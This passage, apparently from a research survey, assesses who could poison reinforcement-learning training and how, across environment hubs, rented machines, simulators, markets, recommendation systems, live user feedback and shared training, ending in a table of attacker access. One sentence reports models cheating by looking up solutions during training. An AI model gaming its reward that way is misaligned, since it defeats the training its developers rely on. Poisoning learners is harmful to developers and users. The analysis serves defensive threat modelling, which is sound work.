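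Public collections of environments have fewer barriers between author and user. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* is an interview with the makers of one such collection, at Prime Intellect. The collection's environments do not rely on Docker, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. This design suggests that a user who adds no other isolation may give a downloaded environment the same opportunities as a malicious package.

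Some training runs may also let a model search the web. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that cheat by looking up a solution. If the search reaches live websites, the owners of those sites could influence what the model reads and therefore which answers earn a reward. But to target one company's training run, an outsider would have to guess which pages its model is likely to open.

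### Roads, markets and recommendations

Tampering with a physical site can be hard to trace. Xu notes that a learner observes conditions such as road friction only through their effects, so a vehicle's records might show that it skidded but not that someone had wet the road. But a person at the roadside can affect only the training that takes place there, and Rathbun and colleagues note that robot developers use simulators largely to avoid expensive experiments on real hardware. The attacker also has to return or stay long enough to have an effect. It is unclear what they would gain unless they are a competitor or want to cause an accident, and there are simpler ways to cause one.

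A trader can influence what a rival's trading program learns by placing orders, and can watch how the program responds if its trades are identifiable. If the program trains on past prices, though, the attacker has to act before the rival collects the data and cannot adjust the attack during training. Orders large enough to move prices cost money, and many countries prohibit misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. The possible profit gives traders a clear motive, but it is still conjecture that they could poison a learner this way.

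Recommendation systems give attackers the best combination of access and motive. Buyers and sellers supply the clicks and reviews, a seller can see within days whether a product has moved up the list, and a higher position brings more sales. Xu says that people have already used fake clicks and comments to push products up the rankings. Grosse and colleagues quote a remark that "attackers don't compute gradients", and this fits the seller, who does not need to know how the system learns.

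Xu gives three examples of poisoned RL policies: fake clicks, a chatbot corrupted by Twitter users, and stickers that make self-driving cars misread traffic signs. None shows that anyone has poisoned a deployed reinforcement learner. Fake clicks can raise a product's rank in a system that simply counts them, and the chatbot may not have learned from rewards. The stickers are a test-time attack because they fool a model that has already been trained. Lu and colleagues suggest interactive billboards and content tags as other possible routes into such systems, but they ran all their experiments in simulated tasks.

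### Access by setting

The table rates the access an attacker could get in each setting, not the chance that someone will use it. "Plausible" means the attacker's ordinary role already provides the access. "Conditional" means the attacker needs something else, such as a stolen password, a particular system design or a large number of accounts. "Remote" means the role gives the attacker no realistic way to get the access. The last column covers people who can only supply messages, tasks or actions that the environment's rules allow. The ratings for user feedback and shared training are based on the evidence in the two preceding sections, including INTELLECT-2 and Cursor's training on live users.

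| Setting and attacker | Stored experience or updates | Rewards | Environment's response to actions | Messages, tasks or permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training: an outsider | Conditional: needs a break-in | Conditional: needs access to the reward code | Conditional: needs access to the simulator's files | Remote: outsiders have no part in private training |
| Rented machines: the provider's staff | Conditional: depends on how well the provider isolates customers' work | Conditional: the reward code must run on the rented machine | Conditional: the simulator must run there too | Remote: hosting gives staff no role in the task |
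| Software package: its publisher or a hijacker | Plausible: the code can run inside the training program | Plausible: the same program often calculates rewards | Conditional: the code must be able to reach the simulator | Conditional: the code must handle the learner's inputs |
| Simulator: its developer | Conditional: needs extra code that reaches the training program | Conditional: many simulators do not return rewards | Plausible: the developer decides what each action does | Plausible: the developer can imitate any participant |
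| Bought or public environment: its author | Conditional: needs weak isolation on the victim's machine | Plausible: the grader comes with the task | Plausible: the author writes the simulated software | Plausible: the author writes the instructions |
| Physical site: a visitor | Remote: being there gives no access to the training computer | Conditional: a sensor within reach must supply the reward | Conditional: needs repeated access to the site | Conditional: the site must be open to other people |
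| Market: another trader | Remote: the firm keeps its own training records | Conditional: needs enough trades to affect the firm's profits | Conditional: needs orders large enough to move prices | Plausible: any trader can place orders |
| Recommendation system: a buyer or seller | Remote: the company controls its logs | Conditional: needs enough accounts to outweigh genuine clicks | Conditional: each account affects only its own visits | Plausible: sellers can add items and descriptions |
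| Live user feedback: a user | Remote: users cannot edit stored conversations | Conditional: the company must train on that user's ratings or behaviour | Plausible: the user's reply helps form the next state | Plausible: any user can send a prompt |
| Shared training: a contributor | Plausible: contributors supply answers, weights or gradients | Conditional: contributors must grade their own work | Conditional: each contributor must train in its own environment | Conditional: contributors must be free to choose the tasks |
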